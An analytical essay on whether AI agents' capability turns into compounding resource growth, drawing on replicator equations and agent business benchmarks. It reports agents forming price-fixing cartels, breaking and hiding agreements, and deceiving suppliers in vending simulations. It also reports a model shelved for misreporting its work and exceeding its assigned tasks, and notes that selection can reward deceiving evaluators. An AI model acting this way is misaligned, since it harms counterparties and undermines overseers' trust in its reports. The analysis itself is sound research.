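# Capability and competitive growth among AI agents: when an advantage becomes faster growth, and what prevents it

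## What it means for capability to set an agent's growth rate

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, such as trading shares, writing software, negotiating a price or running an online shop. Agents compete when they seek the same customers, contracts or computing power. Writers on AI often assume that the more capable agent gains resources faster, in proportion to its lead, for as long as the lead lasts. Capability here means how well an agent performs tasks when tested, so any statement about it depends on the test or scale used. An agent's growth rate is the proportional increase, per month or per year, in what it holds, whether money, computing power or running copies of itself. Capability and growth rate are different quantities, so a claim that one determines the other needs an argument.

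Small differences in growth rate matter because growth compounds. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and one grows by 10% a month while the other grows by 11%. After a year, the slower agent has 1.10¹² = 3.138 times its starting resources, and the faster one has 1.11¹² = 3.498 times. The faster agent then holds 3.498 / (3.138 + 3.498), or about 52.7%, of their combined resources.

| Time | Slower agent | Faster agent | Ratio | Faster agent's share |
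|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 year | 3.138 | 3.498 | 1.115 | 52.7% |
| 5 years | 304.5 | 524.1 | 1.721 | 63.3% |
| 10 years | about 92,700 | about 274,600 | 2.962 | 74.8% |

A growth advantage of one percentage point a month makes little difference after one year but a considerable difference after ten. The result in the last row, however, depends on the slower agent growing almost 93,000-fold and on nothing narrowing the gap between the two rates for the whole decade. Even if both rates hold, the faster agent needs a little over twenty years to reach a 90% share.

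The larger the gap in growth rates, the sooner the faster-growing agent holds most of the wealth. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on how AI systems might outgrow humanity, imagines two investors who start with $50 each. One doubles the money every year and the other triples it. At those rates, the tripling investor holds 60% of the combined wealth after one year and 98% after ten. The essay concludes that the actor with the highest growth rate ends up with about 100% of the wealth.

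### From growth rates to shares

The rule behind the table is the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to track how the mix of types in a population changes. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) gives the version for separate time steps: a type's new share is its old share times its own growth factor, divided by the average growth factor. In the first month of the example that is 0.5 × 1.11 / 1.105, so the faster agent moves from 50% to 50.23%. In continuous time the equation reads:

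change in share per unit of time = share × (own growth rate − average growth rate)

The average weights each competitor by its current share. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) derives the equation in a few lines. It starts with several types, each growing at its own rate times its own size. A type's share is its size divided by the total. When this share is differentiated, the total's growth rate enters with a minus sign, and that rate equals the average growth rate.

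Baez allows each type's growth rate to depend on the sizes of all the types at once. He notes that almost any system of changing positive quantities fits this form, because a type's growth rate can always be defined as its rate of change divided by its size. The replicator equation is therefore nearly true by definition. It applies equally to AI agents, bacteria and pension funds, and it has no term for capability. Any disagreement would be about what determines the growth rates.

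With two competitors the equation takes a very convenient shape. The logarithm of the ratio between them changes at a speed equal to their growth advantage, which is the difference between their growth rates:

log(A/B) at time t = log(A/B) at the start + (growth rate of A − growth rate of B) × t

If the advantage is constant, the graph is a straight line. In the example, the slope is log 1.11 − log 1.10, or 0.00905 a month. (It is slightly less than 0.01 because 10% and 11% are monthly compounded rates. The continuous rates are 9.53% and 10.44%.) Over twelve months, that adds up to 0.109, which is the logarithm of the 1.115 ratio in the table.

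The log ratio is a better gauge of competition than the share itself, because the same advantage moves the share by very different amounts depending on where it starts. If the faster agent starts with 1% of the total instead of 50%, it has 2.9% after ten years. That is a gain of less than two percentage points, compared with almost 25 for the agent that started at 50%, yet the log ratio rises by the same amount in both cases. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, writes the speed at which the share changes between two types as the advantage times one share times the other, which is greatest when the shares are equal and close to zero when either is tiny. A dominant agent and a negligible one can therefore have quite different growth rates for years before anyone notices from their market shares.

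The line stays straight only under certain conditions. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, which compares competing lines of cancer cells, predicts the slope from each line's own growth rate, assuming that both grow exponentially and do not interact. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* likewise requires that the two types do not affect each other and that crowding does not change the difference between their growth rates. Two AI agents that bid for the same contracts do interact, so their growth rates when each has a market to itself may be a poor guide to how they grow when they compete.

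If cheaper chips raise both agents' growth rates by the same amount, the difference between the rates stays the same, so the improvement doesn't affect their shares. The same is true when conditions vary over time, as in a boom or a shortage that affects all agents equally. *On the asymptotic behavior of the solutions to the replicator equation* (2009) notes that the replicator equation doesn't change if one adds the same term to every growth rate, provided the term depends only on the total population.

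For the same reason, an agent can grow quickly and still lose share. If a third agent joins the example, equal in size to the others and growing at 13% a month, the average growth rate becomes 11.33%. The 11% agent then loses share from the first month, although it still gains on the 10% agent at the same rate as before. Krug describes the same effect in bacteria, where a second beneficial mutation raises the population's average fitness and so reduces the advantage of the first.

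### Ordered, proportional, lasting

"Capability sets growth" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The weakest mapping is ordered, meaning only that the more capable agent grows faster by some amount. In a proportional mapping, doubling the capability lead on a stated scale doubles the growth advantage. In a lasting mapping, the growth advantage persists and the gap in resources compounds.

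The claim that an agent's growth rate is proportional to its capability is meaningless without a scale for measuring capability. Suppose three agents, Low, Middle and High, answer 80%, 90% and 95% of the questions on a test correctly. In percentage points, Middle leads Low by 10 and High leads Middle by 5, so High's lead is half as large. Their error rates are 20%, 10% and 5%, so each lead is one halving of the error rate, and the two leads are equal on that scale. Their odds of a correct answer are 4, 9 and 19 to one, which makes High's lead over Middle twice Middle's lead over Low. All three descriptions are accurate, but if the agents grow by 10%, 11% and 12% a month, growth rises in proportion to capability only on the scale that counts halvings of the error rate.

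A composite index does not help, since whoever builds it chooses the weights and the units. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* makes explicit that a growth advantage has a natural unit, one over time. Test scores have no such unit, so turning points into growth per month takes a conversion factor, which has to be measured for a particular test in a particular market. With two agents some conversion factor always fits, so a real test of proportionality needs at least three. It also needs a scale fixed before anyone looks at the growth figures, because one can make any ordered mapping from scores to growth proportional by choosing the scale afterwards.

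Ordered mappings avoid this problem because the three agents rank the same on all three scales. But the word "fitness" can cause a different problem with these mappings. Biologists use it to mean reproductive success, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses it to mean how widely an AI system propagates. In both senses, "fitter agents spread faster" is true by definition, and it is easily confused with "more capable agents spread faster", which is a factual claim that could be false.

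Whether the advantage lasts matters more for the final outcome than how large it is. In Krug's two-type model, with constant growth rates and no chance events, the faster type eventually dominates if it was present at the start. The size of its advantage affects only how long this takes. This result depends on the growth rates staying constant. If the 11% agent loses its advantage after one year, because its rival has caught up or its customers have stopped caring about the difference, its share stays at 52.7%. If the advantage halves every year, the log ratio rises by 0.109 in the first year and 0.054 in the second, approaching a total of 0.217, and the agent's share never passes 55.4%.

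Not every fading advantage has such a limit. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their own successors, and gives an example with two lines of descent. One line stays the same size, while the other multiplies its size in generation t by t/(t+1), which is half at first, then two thirds, then three quarters. The second line's disadvantage shrinks towards zero, but after t generations it has only 1/(t+1) of its original size, so its share also goes to zero. The outcome depends on the sum of the advantages over time, which may or may not have a ceiling. Harris also shows that a line can repeatedly come close to taking over without ever doing so, when its growth fluctuates enough for the rival to keep recovering.

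So capability keeps setting an agent's growth rate only while the agent keeps its lead and that lead still produces growth. Rivals can close the lead, but even an agent that stays ahead on every test can lose its growth advantage as the market it serves fills up.

### From a test score to a share of resources

Several steps separate the capability that a test measures from a share of resources. The agent has to turn capability into earnings against rivals. Someone has to put the earnings back into growth, or else decide for other reasons to run more copies. And the resulting growth has to exceed the average. For an agent that lives on its earnings, one can write the growth rate as a product:

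growth rate = earnings per unit of resources held × reinvestment share × resources gained per unit reinvested

The reinvestment share is the fraction of the gains that goes back into growth rather than to the owner. Suppose the weaker agent earns 20% a month on what it holds and the stronger one earns 22%, each reinvests half, and each reinvested dollar adds a dollar of resources. They then grow at 10% and 11% a month, as in the opening example. If the stronger agent's owner withdraws a little more and leaves 45%, its growth rate drops to 9.9%, and it slowly loses share even though it still earns more per dollar. The last factor in the product, the resources added per reinvested dollar, may also change as the agent grows, which is the question of returns to scale of reinvestment.

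Capability enters this product through earnings, which it only loosely determines. A test usually scores an agent on a fixed list of tasks, regardless of how other agents do, but an agent's earnings depend on who else is selling. Suppose one agent resolves 90% of customer complaints and another resolves 95%. A client who always hires the best gives all of its work to the second, but a client who needs only 85% picks whichever is cheaper, so the five-point lead gives the second agent no advantage with that client.

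Copying also need not depend on earnings. In Harris's model, an AI lineage's growth is the amount of computing power that humans allocate to it, based on either measured performance on a task or their own judgement. When humans use their own judgement, things other than capability can raise the growth rate. Harris finds that if deceiving the evaluators adds to an AI's allocation beyond what its real ability brings, the process selects for both ability and deception. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe more broadly in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers, consumers and regulators all influence which models people use, ban or copy. They also distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist where no adaptation is possible. An agent may win repeatedly without growing if nobody has made its growth depend on winning.

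An agent's share depends on the total it is measured against. An agent that handles three quarters of the agent-run trade in second-hand cameras may hold a negligible part of the world's computing power, so an argument about control over the economy cannot rely on shares of the camera market.

### What is growing

An AI agent usually doesn't own the resources it gains. Suppose an agent runs an online shop and clears $1,000 in a month. The money belongs to the shop's owner, who may buy more stock, pay for a second copy of the agent, or spend it on something unrelated. The developer of the underlying model collects a fee for each request and may spend it on training a successor. At least four things could grow in this example, and each could grow without the others: the running copy and any budget it controls; the lineage, meaning all running copies and descendants of one model; the owner's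 capital; and the developer's revenue.

Hendrycks's history of web browsers shows that a design's spread can differ from the success of the company that developed it. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer an advantage that had little to do with quality, by requiring it for certain websites and preventing users from removing it. The browser still lost its users as it fell behind. Microsoft then moved to Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. The move spread that technology further but gave Google, which makes Chrome, another competitor. Hendrycks expects the same among AIs, with companies that have weaker designs copying stronger ones. Such copying spreads a design while eroding its developer's advantage.

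For AI agents, the lineage is often the right unit to track, because software is easy to copy. Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. A type with a small advantage is also less likely to die out by chance if it has many members. Krug gives a formula for the chance that a favoured type takes over a population of fixed size in which individuals reproduce and die at random. In a very large population, a type with a 1% advantage takes over about 1% of the time if it starts with one individual, about 63% of the time if it starts with 100, and more than 99% of the time if it starts with 500. The formula assumes that individuals succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for copies that share the same weights.

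Even when an agent's capability fully determines its present growth, the growth of its lineage over many generations also depends on what its members pass on. Harris allows a program to be excellent at its tasks but poor at designing successors, so that each generation does worse than the last and growth falls towards zero. He rules this out by assuming that fitness has an upper bound and that every program has at least some minimum chance of reproducing a "locked" copy of itself. Under those assumptions, the population converges on the highest fitness it can reach.

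Sometimes a strategy spreads, rather than a whole model. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents played a repeated cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit the strategies that had done well. All the agents in a population ran on the same kind of model, but some strategies did better than others, and a capability test of the model would not have predicted which.

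### Who relies on the assumption

Hendrycks makes the best-known case that natural selection will operate among AIs. He adopts three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and different variants propagate at different rates. He argues for the third on the grounds that agents which are "more accurate, efficient, adaptable, and so on" would be more likely to propagate. His argument needs only this ordered mapping from capability to propagation, because he expects so many generations in a short time that even a slight advantage would add up. But the advantage has to consistently favor the more capable agents, and Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread, so by his account propagation does not depend on capability alone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on his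 paper and includes the argument in a wider survey of dangers from AI.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* relies on the claim that the advantage lasts. Its investor triples the money every year without end, and the conclusion that the faster grower takes nearly everything depends far more on the growth never ending than on the money tripling. The essay also discusses the strategy-stealing assumption, Paul Christiano's premise that any strategy one side uses to gain influence can be used equally well by the other. Under this assumption, the slower side catches up in growth rate and the shares stop changing. The essay gives two reasons the assumption might fail. Humans may not understand what an AI system is doing, or they may understand it but be unable to do it themselves, and either problem would make an advantage in growth rate last.

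## What stronger models earn in bargaining and in markets

For an agent that lives on what it earns, capability affects growth only through earnings. Measuring how much more a better model earns requires changing the model while keeping the goods, the trading partners and the owner's wishes the same. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did roughly this in December 2025. *Project Deal* (2026) describes the company's one-week market, in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees.

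### Bargaining over second-hand goods

Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. The answers went into the instructions for that person's agent, which had a budget of $100. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging platform, without consulting the participants.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and people met afterward to swap the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants did not know until the end that the models differed.

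| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.63 percentage points | 0.057 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The median price was $12 and the mean $20.05, so an extra $2.68 is 22% of the median or 13% of the mean. In one case, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was, with the same seller and buyer. The effect on the chance of a sale just misses the usual 5% threshold. Anthropic treats it as a null result, but a p-value of 0.057 does not rule out an effect.

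More deals do not necessarily mean more earnings. Participants listed about eight items each, so raising each item's chance of selling by 6.63 percentage points adds roughly half a sale per person. If that estimate is right, about three quarters of the 2.07 extra deals were purchases, on which the agent spent money. The purchases may well have pleased the agents' owners, but the price effects are what matter for growth.

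Anthropic notes that its estimates of those price effects may overstate Opus's advantage. It assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own deals, and Opus may have been better at spotting good opportunities. This matters less for an agent's earnings than for a study of haggling, because finding a keener buyer raises earnings just as persuading the same buyer to pay more does.

A bargaining advantage also depends on which model the other side uses, because every dollar the seller gains comes from the buyer. If both sides of a trade switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's $2.68 gain and the buyer's $2.45 saving almost cancel, and the price rises by 23 cents. Once everyone in the market has the stronger model, it gives nobody an advantage over anyone else.

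Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Part of that gap may come from differences in the goods. Anthropic's regression compares prices for the same item, but it has separate terms for the seller's model and the buyer's model and no term for the interaction between them, so it can't show whether Opus's lead over Haiku is worth more against a weak opponent than against a strong one.

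Anthropic describes its results as similar to those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who studied how a model's size affects its ability to negotiate. Instructions mattered much less than the model did. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but after adjusting for the higher asking prices these participants had set, Anthropic found that the instruction had no significant effect on what they sold or what they paid.

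People whose agents used Haiku, the weaker model, did not notice that they were worse off. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's deals at 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Owners who don't notice such a difference have little reason to pay for a better agent.

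Project Deal measured earnings but not growth. Each agent had a budget of $100 regardless of its earlier earnings, and Anthropic paid the balance out to the participants, so an agent could not use its gains to get a larger budget or run a second copy. Estimating a growth rate requires further assumptions. Suppose one dealer buys and resells goods in a similar market through Opus, while a rival uses Haiku. The first dealer would gain $5.13 more per item, about a quarter of the mean price. If both reinvested everything and turned over their stock once a month, the first dealer's growth advantage would be around 25 percentage points a month. If they turned it over once a year, the advantage would be about two percentage points a month. Growth therefore depends on turnover as well as bargaining skill, and the 69 colleagues in Project Deal were selling their own belongings, so they would soon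 run out of things to resell.

### Twenty shops and one supplier

In a longer contest, agents can trade with what they earned in earlier rounds. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) put 20 language models in charge of competing shops in a simulated economy. Each shop started with 22,500 units of money, and a run lasted six steps.

Each step has two stages. The shops first bid for stock from a single supplier, each naming a quantity and a price for every item it wants. The highest bids win, and the winners pay what they bid. Each shop then sets its retail prices and writes a slogan of up to 25 words. The simulated buyers have hidden characters (thrifty, ethical, keen on hype or keen on quality), and a program measures how closely the meaning of each slogan matches each character. The closer the match, the more likely the buyer is to consider the shop. The buyer then picks the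 cheapest shop it is considering that has the item in stock.

Zheng and colleagues repeated this ten times and averaged the results, some of which appear below.

| Model | Total profit over six steps | Slogan match | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36,589 | 0.691 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26,104 | 0.675 | 19% |
| o3 | 13,368 | 0.690 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 7,619 | 0.669 | 8% |
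| Phi-4 | 7,565 | 0.677 | 9% |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 1,360 | 0.685 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 616 | 0.685 | 1% |

At the bottom of the full list, Qwen3 30B-A3B earned nothing because it never managed to submit a valid bid, and another model lost 58.

The profit column shows Zheng and colleagues' totals for all six steps, so we can use it to calculate an average growth rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro ended with 22,500 + 36,589 = 59,089, or 2.63 times its starting money. The sixth root of 2.63 is 1.175, so it grew by about 17.5% per step. Phi-4 ended with 30,065, or 1.34 times its starting money, which is about 4.9% per step. Gemini's shop ended with almost twice as much money as Phi-4's. A step has no length in days, so these rates can't be converted into growth per month.

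Growth of 17.5% per step could not last long either. The supplier's whole catalogue is worth 300,000 at its minimum prices, and the supply does not increase between steps. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have enough money to buy the entire catalogue after 17 steps, and any more money could only raise the prices it paid. Zheng and colleagues already see margins shrinking within the six steps, which they attribute to stiffer competition.

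Whether the more capable models earned more depends on what capability means. If it means writing slogans that appeal to the buyers, the models were almost equally capable. All 20 scores lie between 0.639 and 0.691, and their rank correlation with profit is only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. DeepSeek V3.2's slogans appealed to the buyers about as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but it earned a sixtieth as much. One reason for the weak correlation is that the shops settled on similar messages after the first step, so none of them could gain much from a better one.

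A model's size is an equally poor guide to its earnings. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, yet it earned more than every other open-weight model in the test, including ERNIE 4.5 with 300 billion and DeepSeek V3.2 with 671 billion. It came within 54 units of GPT-4o. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its training on reasoning, and the three most profitable models also reason at length before they answer. That explanation is plausible, but the 20 models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

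Rich shops differed from poor ones most clearly in whether they had anything to sell. The share of demand that a shop met has a rank correlation of 0.88 with its profit. A strong correlation is expected, because a shop can only profit from goods that it sells, but it helps explain why slogans mattered so little. A shop that lost the auction had nothing to sell, whatever its slogan. Winning the auction did not guarantee a high profit, however. OpenAI's o3 met nearly twice as much of its demand as Gemini 2.5 Pro did but earned about a third as much, partly because it kept 10% of its revenue as profit while Gemini kept 17%.

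Zheng and colleagues call the result "winner-take-most", which seems too strong for their figures. The market share of the four largest shops rose from 23% to 33%, and the ranking kept changing. The researchers also argue that early success led to more success, because a shop with cash can bid for more stock. That may be true, but a shop that bids well in the first step probably bids well in the third, with or without the extra cash. Giving a weak model a large starting sum would help separate the two explanations, but every shop started with the same amount.

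Newer models have replaced the 2024 and 2025 models in *Market-Bench*, so its ranking is out of date. Predicting profit from a single score may still be difficult.

### The same task with and without rivals

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, scores models both on their own and against competitors, which neither of the previous experiments does. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. It has to order stock, set prices, pay daily fees and negotiate with suppliers, some of which try to cheat it. Deliveries can arrive late or not at all, and customers ask for refunds. In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location, where they can undercut one another, trade and exchange messages.

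The clearest comparison of solo and competitive earnings comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each of the three models started with $500 and ran alone six times, and the three then competed in four Arena games. The solo balance serves as a capability score on a fixed task, and the Arena balance shows how much a model with that capability earns against rivals.

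| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol came first both times and won three of the four games. The other two swapped places. The three do not fit a proportional mapping either. Alone, Grok's lead over Opus 5.5 was a quarter of GPT-6 Sol's lead over Opus 5.5. Proportionality would give Grok a quarter of GPT-6 Sol's Arena lead as well, or about $610. Instead Grok finished $164 behind. (On a logarithmic scale, the predicted lead is about $655, so the choice of scale doesn't rescue it.)

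However, a gap of $164 over four games could easily be luck. The solo leaderboard gives error margins of roughly $1,000 to $2,100 on its five-run averages, so even Grok's solo lead of $1,302 is uncertain. Andon Labs reads the Arena results as matching the solo ones, which is fair for first place.

An earlier reversal is more striking than Grok's because the solo gap was larger. Claude Opus 4.7 has a solo balance of $10,937 on the leaderboard, while The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5.5 at $7,524, almost a third less. Yet Andon Labs reported that GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

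Press reports sometimes confuse the solo and Arena versions of the test. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol on Andon Labs' solo leaderboard by $11,182 to $9,619, and the two models also competed in the Arena with Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, for example, reports the solo score of $11,182 as the result of "competitive" operation.

Solo and Arena rankings might differ because a model with no rivals can charge a high price and still make the sale, whereas Arena customers almost always buy the cheapest option. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 charged much more for a Coke than its competitors did and held the price even after sales had stopped. It described this to itself as "premium positioning", and it lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The Arena thus tests how an agent responds to other sellers, which matters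 much less when it trades alone.

Opus 4.8 did badly without rivals too, despite being newer than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It also left its machine mostly empty for long stretches and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

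A later model repeated the pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when operating alone, at every level of reasoning effort, and came last of three in the Arena. The same model set a record on Blueprint-Bench, another of the company's tests. A model can evidently lead on one test and still earn less in a particular trade, so forecasting earnings requires a test that resembles the trade.

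### Price agreements and their breach

Arena agents can also earn more by agreeing not to compete. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers and, when they ran short, sold them chocolate bars at a steep markup.

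Such agreements raise every member's profits. If they raise every member's growth rate by the same amount, they leave the members' shares unchanged, as cheaper chips would, and an agent can gain on its partners only by breaking the agreement.

According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were competing to sell drinks that each bought for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

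Suppose customers want 300 bottles and always buy the cheapest. If all three machines charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles at a profit of 65 cents per bottle and makes $65. If one machine charges $2.14, it sells all 300 at a profit of 64 cents and makes $192, while the other two make nothing. The one-cent cut almost triples the cheat's profit, at least until the others respond. Pogled.info's *Капитализъм без осемчасов работен ден*, a Bulgarian article about the same contest, reports that Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus 5 for unfair competition.

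Opus 5 was no more reliable as a partner. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports 11 broken agreements for Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. In one case, Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week, while both rivals were undercutting Kimi K3.

Proposing cartels did not reliably pay. In the five Arena runs that Andon Labs reported for Fable 5, Fable 5 started every cartel but finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5, which never did. One plausible reason is that a cartel's high prices help a seller outside it, who can charge slightly less and still make a good profit. Five runs are too few to establish this. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12.

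The three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026 did not collude, but all of them deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. An agent's vending balance therefore reflects its willingness to cheat as well as its skill. Outside a simulation, a supplier could sue or refuse to deliver again, and the agent would lose some of this income.

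### One machine can only sell so much

An agent running a vending machine has few ways to reinvest its earnings. At first it can buy more stock, which brings in more sales. Once the machine is full and the prices are sensible, additional cash stays in the account. Pogled.info reports that Opus 5 tried to set money aside for a second machine, which the rules did not allow.

Suppose, as a simplification, that GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 each earned their solo profits evenly over the year. Astra, which tops Andon Labs' leaderboard with $15,515, would have earned $41 a day, and Opus 5 would have earned $29. Astra's daily profit would increase its balance by 8.2% on the first day, when it has $500, but by less than 0.3% a day once it has $15,000.

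At the end of the year, Astra had 1.39 times as much money as Opus 5. If their daily incomes stayed the same for ten years, the ratio would rise only to 1.40. If their balances instead compounded at their average first-year rates, it would reach about 26. Both calculations assume Astra is equally good at running a vending machine, and they differ only in whether it can reinvest its income at the same return.

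The leading models do not yet earn as much as a machine can. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make around $63,000 in a year, four times Astra's balance. A more capable agent could therefore pull further ahead of its rivals. But its lead would come from a higher daily income, and the lead would stop compounding unless the agent could add a second machine.

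Competition tightens the limit, as it generally does when agents draw on a shared resource. In the September games, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 finished with about $26,550 between them, less than twice what GPT-6 Sol made with one machine and no competition.

### What it costs to run a better model

A growing agent also has to pay for its own computing power, which Project Deal and *Market-Bench* leave out. In Project Deal, Anthropic did not charge its employees for their agents, and *Market-Bench* subtracts only the cost of goods and storage from a shop's revenue. GPT-4o's 54-unit lead over Phi-4 could disappear if each shop had to pay for its model.

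Coding agents show how large this cost can be. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article on the release of Opus 5, reports results from CursorBench 3.2, a test of programming tasks. Fable 5 completed 70.5% of the tasks at $17.32 per attempt, and Opus 5 completed 70% at $8.23. If a client pays $30 for each completed task and nothing for a failure, Fable 5 brings in an average of $21.15 per attempt, which leaves $3.83 after costs. Opus 5 brings in $21.00, which leaves $12.77. Fable 5, the stronger model, therefore earns $8.94 less per attempt, although it brings in 15 cents more.

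A higher fee makes Fable 5's extra half a percentage point more valuable. The two models earn the same profit per attempt when a completed task is worth about $1,818, and above that Fable 5 earns more. Profit per attempt is the right comparison if the agent has a limited number of jobs and enough money to run either model. If jobs are plentiful and money is short, the better comparison is the return on each dollar of running costs, which is higher for Opus 5 at any fee. At $30 a task, each dollar spent running Opus 5 brings in $2.55, compared with $1.22 for Fable 5. A small agent that reinvests everything would grow faster with Opus 5, the slightly weaker model, until it ran out of clients.

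Which model is cheaper to use depends on how much text each needs to do a job, as well as on its listed price. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token (a short piece of text) as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it costs more on any task where it uses over 40% as many tokens as Sol. On the company's coding index, Astra used about a third as many tokens, cost about the same and scored two points higher. On the more general Intelligence Index, it matched Sol's score with fewer tokens, but not few enough to offset its higher price. Replacing Sol with Astra would slightly help an agent that sells code, but would cut the profits of one whose work resembled the general index.

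Paying for more reasoning can even reduce what an agent earns before computing costs. When Andon Labs lowered Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", the model made considerably more money, though still less than Opus 4.7. At "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its working memory faster and forced it to condense its notes more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made the model lose track of its business.

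## How people decide which agents are copied

The people who pay for an agent's computing power usually also decide how many copies of it run, and they need not spend the agent's earnings on more copies. An AI lineage therefore grows when people choose it, and the traits they reward are the ones that spread. Capability is one of these traits, along with low price, speed, honesty and a pleasant manner.

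The developer decides whether to release a model and when to withdraw it, and customers decide how much to use it in between. Regulators can intervene at any point. Only the developer and its partners can run a closed model, so no copies serve customers before release or after withdrawal. While the model is on offer, the number of running copies follows demand.

### Release: the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

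OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back.

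The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. The improvement and the failure may be connected, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to try a tool it isn't allowed to use. OpenAI had also promoted GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so GPT-6.1 fell short on a trait the company had advertised.

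The test results come from OpenAI itself, and the company had other reasons for caution. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. It is hard to say whether the test results would have stopped the release without these other pressures.

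The decision delayed the lineage but did not end it. OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the new model as OpenAI's most capable for complex professional projects. OpenAI had intended to release a new Astra in October, so customers got it between 17 and 47 days late, depending on the intended date. A delay like this lowers the log ratio between Astra and a rival once but need not change its slope afterwards.

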